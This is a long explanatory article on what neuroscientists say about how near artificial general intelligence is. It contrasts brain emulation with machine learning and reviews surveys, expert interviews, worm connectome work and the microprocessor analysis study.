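# Neuroscientists on how near artificial general intelligence is, and how simulating a brain differs from machine learning

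## Two ways to make a machine intelligent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, learning, remembering, planning and using language. Neuroscience is relevant to AGI because the human brain is the only general intelligence available to study. Neuroscientists who expect AGI to be a long way off often argue that too little is known about how the brain works. The strength of that argument depends on how engineers try to build AGI. They could copy a brain into a computer, but gaps in knowledge of the brain stall that work. They could instead use machine learning, which produced today's leading AI systems and copies very little from the brain.

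### What counts as general

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of AGI, so two experts whose forecasts are decades apart may have different machines in mind. If AGI means matching people at cognitive tasks, such as passing a written exam, a program without a body could qualify. If it means matching people at everything they do, the program must also control a robot about as deft as a person. Clearing a dinner table, which most adults can do, would require it to spot a half-full glass behind a bowl, judge how hard to grip it, carry it past a child and notice that one guest is still eating. AGI in this wider sense cannot arrive before such a robot does, and because it also includes every cognitive task, it cannot arrive before AGI in the narrower sense.

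In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take the narrower view. Their standard is the cognitive breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and they deliberately leave out movement and touch. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, following a model that psychologists built from a century of human test results. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, which are the usual subjects of written exams, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Even without movement and touch, this definition of cognition includes a good deal that exams don't test.

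Others find this kind of definition too narrow or too vague. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do more or less any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this seems to exclude physical tasks such as walking. The paper also doubts that human cognition is general, and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the well-educated-adult standard leaves open whether performing on request is enough. Exams test performance on request, but people also act unprompted, as when they notice that a table needs clearing and clear it. Forecasters who require such initiative will again tend to name a later date. AGI has the cognitive meaning here, except where a source also requires a body,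 motives or consciousness.

### Neurons and their connections

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. Woodruff's *What is a neuron?* compares a neuron to a tree, with branches (dendrites) that take in signals from other cells and a root (the axon) that carries the output. When the combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, or action potential, a brief electrical pulse that travels along the axon. At a synapse, the junction with another cell, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. *Neuromodulation and Individuality* explains that neuromodulators, such as dopamine, often cannot make a neuron fire by themselves but change how it responds to ordinary neurotransmitters. The same wiring can therefore give different results under different chemical conditions. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous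 system and the synapses that join them. White and colleagues published the first complete one in 1986, for the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, as Emmons recounts in *The beginning of connectomics* (2015).

That worm has 302 neurons. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* reports that it has 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, counted 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in the brain of an adult fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, counted more neurons, 166,691, mainly because they also mapped the fly's nerve cord, its counterpart to a spinal cord. The usual figure for a mouse brain is about 70 million neurons, but the number varies by strain. Valério-Gomes, Guimarães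 and colleagues (2018), in *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain*, reported 50.5 million for a common laboratory strain.

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. It is the average for four men's brains, which researchers ground into a uniform suspension so that they could count cell nuclei in small samples. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample of four brains is consistent with a mean anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five women's brains, using the same technique, gave 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. This uncertainty is small compared with the differences between species, since a human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's.

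### Networks that learn

An artificial neural network is a program that consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes on a number that depends on the sum:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and f is a fixed rule, for instance "pass the sum on if it is positive, otherwise pass on zero". The weights determine what the network does, and training sets them. To train a network, engineers choose a loss function, a quantity that is large when the output is far from what they want and small when it is close, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, describes the procedure for large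 language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and similar products. The weights start out random. The network predicts the next words of a text, the algorithm compares the prediction with the real text, and a method called backpropagation corrects the weights. Then the cycle repeats on more text. In reinforcement learning, a related form of training, the algorithm adjusts a system's actions so that they earn more reward. In neither case does anybody look up a weight in a brain.

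The basic design of artificial neural networks comes from early thinking about the brain. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts reduced the neuron to a switch that turns on when enough of its inputs are on, and proved that networks of such switches can carry out logical operations, though a person still had to choose the connections. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a network whose connection strengths changed when it gave a wrong answer. Modern networks still use simple units that add up weighted inputs, and still learn by changing the strength of their connections.

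Typical artificial neural networks leave out most of the brain's other features. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts them at the bottom of its scale of biological realism, where models have only one type of neuron, don't represent time and lack neuromodulators.

### Where the settings come from

A brain simulation and a trained network are both programs with very many adjustable settings. Researchers who simulate a brain base the settings on measurements of it and hope that the behaviour follows. Machine learning engineers start with the behaviour they want and search for settings that produce it.

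The two methods are therefore limited by different things. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. That is more than six times the number in the worm, yet no really good computer model of the worm exists. Modelers lack the data to set each neuron correctly, namely recordings of what the cells do in a living animal and a map of how they connect. Machine learning needs examples or a source of reward, plus a way to score the result. For language, the internet supplied a large number of examples.

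The two approaches also fail differently. A simulation can have realistic parts and still behave unlike the animal because the researchers mismeasured something or left something out. A trained network can perform well on the cases its training covered and badly on others, and its makers may not be able to explain why.

In practice the methods overlap. No laboratory can measure every setting in a brain, so modellers adjust the unknown ones until the digital neurons fire much as the recorded ones did. This is also a search, but it aims to match the activity of real cells instead of succeeding at a task. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Simeon and others, who used recordings from 284 worms to train ordinary artificial networks to predict the next moment of neural activity, with no explicit model of the biophysics. This work uses machine learning to describe a nervous system, and the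 resulting program does not control a real or virtual worm.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", which many writers treat as synonyms, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not its inner workings resemble the original's. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

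Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, and in their terms it is a simulation of the writer. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. This is a strong argument against recovering a particular person from his or her writings, but a weaker one against AGI, which has to match people in general and doesn't need any particular person's childhood memories. AGI does still face the risk that a system fitted to outputs alone will fail in situations unlike its training data.

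The broad sense of "simulation" causes confusion, and even Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, uses the term inconsistently. In his guide he calls large language models very successful brain simulations, but in his essay he says they are not brain simulators, since their architecture differs from the brain's. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, quoted him as saying that they are brain simulators "in a sense". The narrower sense is more useful for comparing the two methods. In this sense, a whole-brain simulation is a computer model of an entire brain whose parts and settings come from measured biology, which excludes language models. A whole-brain emulation is a simulation of this kind that is faithful enough to reproduce the brain's internal dynamics, and so its behaviour.

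Zanichelli and colleagues set thresholds for both "entire" and "faithful". They accept a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. Their minimum requirements for an emulation are much harder to meet. They include a complete and verified connectome, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, and neurons with several compartments each. Simpler models use point neurons, which reduce the whole cell to a single voltage. A model that met every criterion would still only be a candidate, because how closely its predictions match a real brain is measured separately.

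### Three ways of not understanding the brain

Someone who says that nobody understands the brain could have several kinds of understanding in mind. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels of explanation in his book *Vision* (1982). The computational level concerns what a system works out and why, the algorithmic level the procedure it follows, and the implementation level the physical material that carries out the procedure. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil both compute sums, but they use different materials and may use different procedures. In vision, the brain computes how far away objects are, among other things. One possible procedure is to compare the slightly different images in the two eyes, and the tissue that does this includes cells in the visual cortex.

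Simulating a brain relies mostly on knowledge of its tissue. In principle, a team could copy the tissue accurately, run the copy and obtain the behaviour without knowing what procedure produces it. Schons expects understanding to come mostly from building such models rather than to precede them. But the team would still need some theory to decide what to omit, because no computer can hold every molecule of a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues list which biological details matter as a central unresolved question. It is unclear whether a simulation needs gap junctions, particular proteins, neuromodulators or glia, which are non-neuronal cells.

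Machine learning requires almost no knowledge of brain tissue. It does require a goal at Marr's computational level, because a loss function defines what the system should achieve. Training then finds a procedure that nobody had to specify. Ignorance about synapses therefore doesn't block machine learning directly, but researchers could be held back by not knowing what the brain computes if there are abilities they don't know how to score or reward. NeuroAI research, which uses principles from the brain to improve AI and uses AI to model the brain, often works at Marr's algorithmic level, looking for procedures in the brain that AI could use.

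The usual comparison is with flight. Schons points out that aeroplanes fly with jet engines and metal frames, without the feathers and muscles of birds. Marr also used birds, arguing that nobody could explain flight by studying feathers alone and that they had to understand aerodynamics first. Aircraft designers could ignore feathers, but they drew on a theory of lift, whereas machine learning has so far advanced without a comparable theory of intelligence.

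## What neuroscientists have said about when AGI will come

Neuroscientists who discuss AGI in public mostly do so in interviews, and few of them name a year. One survey asked neuroscientists for dates, but for whole-brain emulation, and engineers may well build AGI without emulating a brain. The claim that neuroscientists often judge AGI to be distant therefore rests on statements by several individuals. Neither that survey nor the larger surveys of AI researchers show what most neuroscientists think about when AGI will come. Individual neuroscientists' estimates range from two years to more than a century, partly because they had different machines in mind.

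### Steve Potter's robot butler

Steve Potter, a neuroengineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, helped develop "hybrots", robots controlled by living neurons. Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interviewed him about what neuroscience could do for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015), he thought it would take over a hundred years to develop a robot butler that could convince people it was human. The published text consists of the institute's notes, so the wording may not be Potter's own.

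A butler of this kind has to do much more than a cognitive AGI would. It needs a humanlike body, deft hands and manners good enough to fool the people it serves. A program that could do all of a lawyer's or an accountant's desk work would fail the test. So someone could accept Potter's estimate and still expect cognitive AGI within a few years.

Potter's reason was the brain's complexity. He was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts are much earlier and who, in Potter's view, did not know neuroscience in depth. But Potter did not think AI had to wait for neuroscientists to understand the brain completely. He thought engineers would more likely take useful elements from it one at a time. He found it hard to name past cases in which neuroscience had given AI its higher-level ideas, but thought progress could be much faster if the two fields worked together more.

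He doubted that many of his colleagues cared. Of the roughly 30,000 people who attend the Society for Neuroscience's meeting, he guessed that about 20 wanted human-level AI. He said most want to learn how something works, such as the auditory system. His guess was about what neuroscientists want, not what they expect, but if he was roughly right, few of them in 2015 had a professional reason to think about when human-level AI would arrive. Neuroscientists have more contact with AI now. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, links the field's better atlases, tools and models to advances in AI.

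AI specialists of the same period gave much earlier dates. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median estimate was a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Potter's butler would arrive at least 40 years after 2075, though some of that difference must be because the butler needs a convincing body.

### Seventeen speakers in 2023

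*Will AI ever be as flexible as human intelligence?* (Cashin-Garbutt and Kim, 2023) collects short answers to its title question from 17 researchers who had given seminars at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. The centre published it in March 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. None of the researchers gave a year for when this might happen, though the question did not ask for one. They were also a convenience sample, since one institute had invited them all to speak, and they included Dileep George, who worked at DeepMind.

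Several speakers hedged, so any sorting of their answers is approximate.

| Could AI become as flexible as people? | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Yes, or probably | Aronov, Barth, George, Goltstein, Jin, Vendrell-Llopis, and Walton for certain fields |
| Possibly, with large reservations | Fenton, Long, Roska |
| Not at present, or unsure | Alexander, King |
| No, or probably not | Guillamón Vivancos, Russo |
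| Did not say | Harris, Laurent, Platt |

Seven of the 17 thus leaned towards yes and two towards no. Dmitriy Aronov of Columbia University thought that AI could, and "some day" would, completely replicate everything a human does. His answer is compatible with almost any date, as are most of the other positive answers.

Four speakers said that AGI would require understanding the brain first. Teresa Guillamón Vivancos, of the Instituto de Neurociencias in Alicante, was the most categorical, saying, "If we don't understand everything first, I doubt we can put it outside ourselves." Eleonora Russo of the University of Mainz argued that if the mind is purely physical, nothing should stop people from building it into a machine once they understand its physical elements. She added that people will never understand the mind completely, and called the question controversial.

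Michael Long of New York University expected a ceiling on performance until researchers fully understood how cell types, dendrites and circuits fit together. He gave the example of machine-learning models that reproduce the spikes of neurons in visual areas but reveal little about what caused them. Those are models of brain activity, and it is less clear that the same ceiling applies to a language model, which only has to do its task well.

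Xin Jin of East China Normal University also thought that researchers first have to understand how the brain does its job, but he made the opposite forecast. Although he said they know very little about how the brain manages to be both flexible and reliable, he "totally" believed that AI would become as intelligent and flexible as people, if not more so. Once researchers understood how the brain learns, he reasoned, engineers could build its way of learning into machines that never tire. The need to understand the brain first therefore implies a late date for AGI only if that understanding is expected to come slowly. Jin was hopeful about reaching it, whereas Russo thought it would never be complete.

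Two others came close to making understanding the brain a precondition. Andrew King of the University of Oxford said that networks trained to recognise speech were nowhere near as good as a real brain, so they must lack key elements of what it does. He left open whether the remedy was to learn more about the brain or whether the networks worked on different principles. Andrew Alexander of Boston University pointed to the many biological computations that scientists have hardly begun to study, but thought that advances in AI might still succeed if new kinds of computing hardware accompanied them. Counting both would bring the total to six of 17.

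Only Alexander and André Fenton of New York University said that AGI was far off. Fenton saw no obstacle in principle, but his intuition was "not for a very long time" because AI leaves out so much biology, such as changes in which genes a cell uses and which proteins it makes. He suspected that these processes affect how the whole system behaves and that engineers cannot fully abstract them away. He conceded that a machine might not need them to drive a car, but thought they might help someone to become a better political leader. His argument does not depend on gaps in what neuroscientists know about the brain.

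Other speakers raised concerns that have little to do with knowledge of the brain. Nuria Vendrell-Llopis of the University of California, Berkeley, thought motivation was the harder problem, because people still had to tell an AI model what to do. She would not count a system that only performs on request as AGI, nor would anyone who includes initiative in the definition. Botond Roska, of the Institute of Molecular and Clinical Ophthalmology in Basel, made a similar point. He could imagine a robot that copied all of a person's movements, but he highly doubted that one AI robot could create another to its own design. Alison Barth of Carnegie Mellon University thought that energy costs would limit AI's usefulness and noted that machines, unlike animals, do not repair themselves. Mark Walton, also of Oxford, wondered whether AI could judge when to be flexible and when to persist, like a mathematician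 who spends decades on one problem.

The next day the institute published ten speakers' views in *Will artificial general intelligence one day be conscious?* (Cashin-Garbutt and Kim, 2023). The introduction supposed that someone had already built AGI, so the speakers said almost nothing about timing. Their answers show, however, that some calls for more knowledge of the brain concern consciousness. King, who had left open whether flexibility requires such knowledge, said that people need to understand more of what happens in the human brain before they can even ask whether a machine is conscious.

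### Shorter forecasts

Some people with a background in neuroscience have given much earlier dates than Potter's. Adam Marblestone was a research scientist on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs Convergent Research, an organisation whose projects include cheaper methods of mapping brains. In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how soon transformative AI would come (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). Marblestone said his timelines might be in the "10-year-ish range", or about 2035.

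His estimate was a hunch, based mainly on his sense that large language models are "weirdly different" from the brain. He suspected that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised loss functions, which switch on in different areas at different stages of development, whereas a language model mostly learns from one simple loss. He would have been more confident that the field was on the right path if abilities like GPT-5's had come from systems that plan and learn from reward, such as DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero. But he did not strongly claim that language models could not reach AGI, and he said he had not worked on AI since they took off.

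Marblestone also has a professional stake in how soon AGI arrives. He told Patel that brain mapping would have little practical relevance to AI if transformative systems arrived around 2027, but could make a difference if they took ten years. His estimate may still be right, but his stake in it is a reason to give more weight to his arguments than to the estimate itself.

An earlier forecast comes from a collection of more than 150 essays about life in 2040, which Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, gathered from experts. In November 2023 a contributor who claimed expertise in neuroscience, neural networks and cognitive architectures predicted self-improving AGI in three to 15 years, or between late 2026 and late 2038. The contributor thought change would have to be "astonishingly slow" for AGI to take until 2040, even though the essay describes an AGI that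 is self-aware and acts on its own, a higher bar than matching people at cognitive tasks.

Demis Hassabis, who took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before co-founding DeepMind, has given the earliest date. In an October 2026 profile, Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected AGI within two to three years. He meant cognitive AGI, which is far easier to reach than Potter's butler. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that he stepped back from running DeepMind day to day in August 2026 and is now its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.

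Hassabis has quickly shortened his estimate. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces it from five to ten years in December 2025, to around 2030 or sooner in May 2026, to 2028 or 2029 in October. Marblestone's estimate of ten years was at the far end of Hassabis's December 2025 range. Hassabis cited progress in AI, including agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, rather than a discovery about the brain. In April 2026 he still listed unsolved problems, including continuous learning from experience, memory and consistent reasoning.

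There are also reasons to be cautious about Hassabis's forecast. He holds a senior position at a company that sells AI, and he has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He also knows what his laboratory's unreleased systems can do, which few outsiders can know. Both his incentives and this knowledge could make his forecast earlier, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each contributes.

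Marblestone, Hassabis and the anonymous contributor are probably not typical neuroscientists, because they have all also worked on AI or claim expertise in it. But some people with a background in both fields, such as Potter, don't predict an early date. People outside neuroscience have disagreed just as widely. When the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked technologists and "visionaries" how soon computers would be as capable as human brains, their answers ranged from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years" (Crowder, 2017).

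### When neuroscientists expect a brain emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (*PLOS One*, 2025). Most of the survey was about how brains store long-term memories. The last part was about whole-brain emulation, because an emulation that recalled an animal's memories would show that the copied structures had held them.

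The sample consisted of 33 specialists on engrams, the physical traces of memory, and 279 people who had appeared in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Response rates were low, at 12.1% and 7.3% respectively, even though the researchers offered gift cards worth $75 to the specialists and $20 to the others. The invitations mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for brain emulation had no special reason to reply. About three-quarters of those who started the questionnaire finished it. The researchers note that COSYNE represents only one part of neuroscience. That part has close ties to computer modelling, so laboratory neuroscientists in general might answer differently.

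The researchers set a strict standard for emulation: nobody should be able to tell the copy's behaviour from the original's. They asked by what year somebody would have emulated at least one worm (*C. elegans*), one mouse and one human. For each species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
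|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human figures are less precise than they look because respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years, which ended with 2200 and "never". The options on either side of 2125 were 2095 and 2150, so someone whose estimate was 2112 or 2135 would have rounded it to 2125.

Respondents were less sure when a human brain would be emulated than whether it ever would be. Only 10.3% gave less than a 10% chance that anyone would ever do it. Most (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, but they reached no consensus on how much finer detail an emulation would need. Asked about an ideal case in which a team had a complete structural map of an animal's brain and detailed recordings from its cells, the median respondent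 gave a 62% chance that an emulation with the animal's long-term memories would be possible in theory.

None of this is a forecast of AGI. A neuroscientist who thinks machine learning will produce AGI before brain emulation does could expect AGI in 2030 and the first emulation of a human brain in 2125.

The survey does imply a loose latest date for AGI. An emulated human brain could do any cognitive task that the original person could do, so it would count as AGI on the cognitive definition, unless one refuses to call a copied brain an AI system. Anyone who expects a human emulation by a certain year should therefore expect AGI by then too. On this reasoning, the median respondent should give at least even odds of AGI by about 2125. The survey doesn't show how much earlier these neuroscientists think it might come.

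Potter's date for the butler, some time after 2115, is close to the survey's median for a human emulation. Both dates are for duplicating a human being, which for Potter included the ability to pass for one. This agreement suggests that some neuroscientists think an artificial person is about a century away. They might give a different date for a program that matches people at cognitive work.

### How AI researchers compare

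AI Impacts, the project behind the Potter interview, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them.

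Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In earlier rounds, the year given for the same odds was 2061 (in 2016), 2059 (in 2022) and 2047 (in 2023). "Every task" sounds broader than AGI in the cognitive sense, so the same people might have named an earlier year for AGI. The survey probably underrepresented staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which it drew its sample.

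Set beside the neuroscientists' answers, these figures appear to show a large gap between the fields.

| Respondents | Date of survey | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Neuroscientists (Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues) | August–October 2024 | Somebody has emulated a human brain | 2125 |

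But the first two rows come from the same survey. AI researchers gave a date 56 years later when they were asked about occupations instead of tasks. This is odd, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, and the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain it. If a change of wording can move one group's answer by half a century, the 83 years between 2042 and 2125 cannot measure how much neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree. The two groups were estimating different events, and neither was asked the other's question.

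*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of experts may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about their own field. Neuroscientists may have the opposite bias, since people who spend their careers studying the brain's complexity may overestimate how much of it a machine needs. The review also says that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI.

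Other expert polls tend to leave out neuroscientists. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asks a panel of experts about AI every month, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's members as computer scientists, economists and technologists.

A more recent but much weaker poll suggests that AI researchers' timelines for AGI have continued to shorten. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five. The poll defined AGI as able to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, with no body required. With so few respondents, the percentages could easily be off by several points,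 and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

In the same poll, 52.4% said AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years, at least 18% of the respondents must have held both views. Jin was also optimistic despite believing that something basic was missing.

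## The case that AGI is distant because the brain is not understood

Four of the 17 researchers who answered the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's question in 2023 said that people would have to understand the brain before they could build AGI. That alone gives no date, and one of the four, Xin Jin, was optimistic. An argument for a late date needs some further claims:

1. The human brain is the only general intelligence that anyone knows of.
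2. To build another, engineers must know how the brain produces intelligence.
3. Neuroscientists know little about how it does so.
4. Finding out will take decades.

If all four claims are true, AGI is at least decades away. People who make the argument usually focus on how little neuroscientists know about the brain, and say much less about why engineers would have to understand it to build AGI.

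Careful defenders of the argument say engineers must understand the brain's principles, including what it computes, how it learns, and which of its parts matter, but not what every synapse is for. Nobody has a separate theory of general intelligence to design from, so engineers who ignore the brain have no plan to follow and no way to tell how much their systems lack.

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded the Allen Institute, made a well-known version of this case with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in 2011. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the software for human-level AI could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains in some way, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Showing that AGI is distant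 requires ruling out early success by any of these routes. Duplication fails if nobody can measure the brain's parts well enough. Building from scratch without a theory means searching among possible programs, and evolution's search took hundreds of millions of years. The comparison with evolution is weaker than it sounds, because engineers can choose what to reward and can run a trial in far less time than an animal's life.

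### How little neuroscientists know

Few neuroscientists would dispute that they know little about the brain. Adrienne Fairhall, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Washington, wrote in *In Silico* (2021), a commentary on large brain projects, that "everyone agrees that we do not yet understand how brains work." She added that the field cannot satisfactorily explain even basic functions such as memory. Ed Lein, who studies the cell types of the human brain, said in *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity"* that his field is "incredibly far from a deep understanding" of the human brain.

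Tal Yarkoni disagrees in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* He thinks neuroscientists already know quite a lot. He expects a neuroscientist in 2118 to have vastly more collective knowledge to draw on but not to personally understand the brain much better, since one person can only take in so much. If "understanding the brain" means that somebody can hold the whole explanation in mind, it may never happen, and it would be a poor milestone for predicting when AGI will arrive.

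General statements like these don't show what is missing, or why it has been so hard to get. Some particular cases do.

### The worm

Nobody has produced a model of the worm *C. elegans* that the field accepts as an emulation, though its nervous system ought to be the easiest to copy. The worm has only 302 neurons and is cheap to keep, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986.

One reason is that the diagram combines several worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the 1986 team pieced it together from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Researchers have since mapped about ten individuals and found that as many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age. It isn't clear how much these differences matter.

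A bigger problem is that a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not what signals pass between them. Zanichelli and colleagues list several measurements that modellers still lack.

| What a modeller needs | What researchers have |
|---|---|
| The activity of all the neurons at once | Recordings of about half of them, in the head, in sessions of 16 minutes with fewer than two readings per second |
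| The electrical properties of each neuron | Direct recordings for a small subset of ion channels, the pores that carry a cell's currents; modellers infer the others from different species |
| The strength, delay and duration of each synapse's effect | Partial data |
| Every gap junction | Incomplete maps, because the usual images often miss them |
| The effects of neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release as signals | 461 matched pairs of peptide and receptor, which no simulation yet includes |

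The chemistry missing from the wiring diagram affects behaviour. A team led by Randi used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the diagram did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act away from synapses.

Modellers fill such gaps with estimates. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, has a simulated body that crawls but sends nothing back to the simulated neurons. In BAAIWorm, from 2024, the body does send signals back. BAAIWorm models 136 neurons in fine detail, and its worm zigzags towards a chemical as a real one does, but its makers could check only five of the neurons against direct electrical recordings. A real worm also sleeps, learns which smells go with food, and changes its search pattern when food runs out. Simeon and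 others trained artificial networks on worm recordings, and these could predict the neurons' activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting the full 180 steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms, about 30 times as many as the team had.

The worm is good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough, but weaker evidence about how long the remaining work will take. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and say that no single laboratory has all the skills needed to build a complete worm model. The tools are also recent. Nobody could switch on worm neurons with light until 2005. In 2023 Haspel and others proposed to work out the input and output of every neuron in the worm through thousands of hours of such experiments. That is a large project, but it is unlikely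 to take a century. Some of the delay since 1986 is therefore due to how few people have worked on the problem.

### The microprocessor

Even with the missing measurements, neuroscientists might not know how to interpret them. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They analysed a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely, as if it were a brain, and compared the results with how it is known to work.

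The device was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The Atari games console used a nearly identical version. The chip has 3,510 transistors. Enthusiasts had photographed it, traced all its connections and written a simulation accurate enough to run old games. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as if they were behaviours of an animal. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with neurons.

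They disabled the transistors one at a time, much as researchers study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the others stopped only one game, because they do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that the other two games did not need. A researcher could have wrongly announced the discovery of a *Donkey Kong* transistor from such a result.

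Other methods misled them in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot drawn on the screen had a certain brightness. In a neuron, this might suggest a role in vision, but the transistors Jonas and Kording singled out had no direct part in setting the dot's brightness. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms resembling brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which others identified some influences correctly but, in *Pitfall*, missed the obvious effect of the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running results, on the other registers. When they reduced all the activity to six underlying patterns, some tracked the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip processes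 information.

An electrical engineering student can give that explanation in a few sentences. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit, stores the result and fetches the next instruction. None of the methods produced anything like this description, even with perfect data.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from chips to brains. They used standard methods in a deliberately naive way, and recorded the chip only while the games were starting up. Brains may also divide work among specialised regions in a way that suits these methods better. But the chip has one kind of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron, so in many respects the chip should have been easier to understand.

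People who cite the study to show how difficult neuroscience is tend to leave out that the wiring diagram was good enough to run the games. At least for the chip, a team that knew the connections and how a transistor behaves could make a perfect copy without any idea of what an instruction is.

### Many settings for one rhythm

Eve Marder of Brandeis University has for decades studied a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which groups of cells fire in a fixed, repeating order. In 2004 Marder, Astrid Prinz and Dirk Bucher simulated millions of versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and cell properties. Many very different combinations produced almost the same rhythm.

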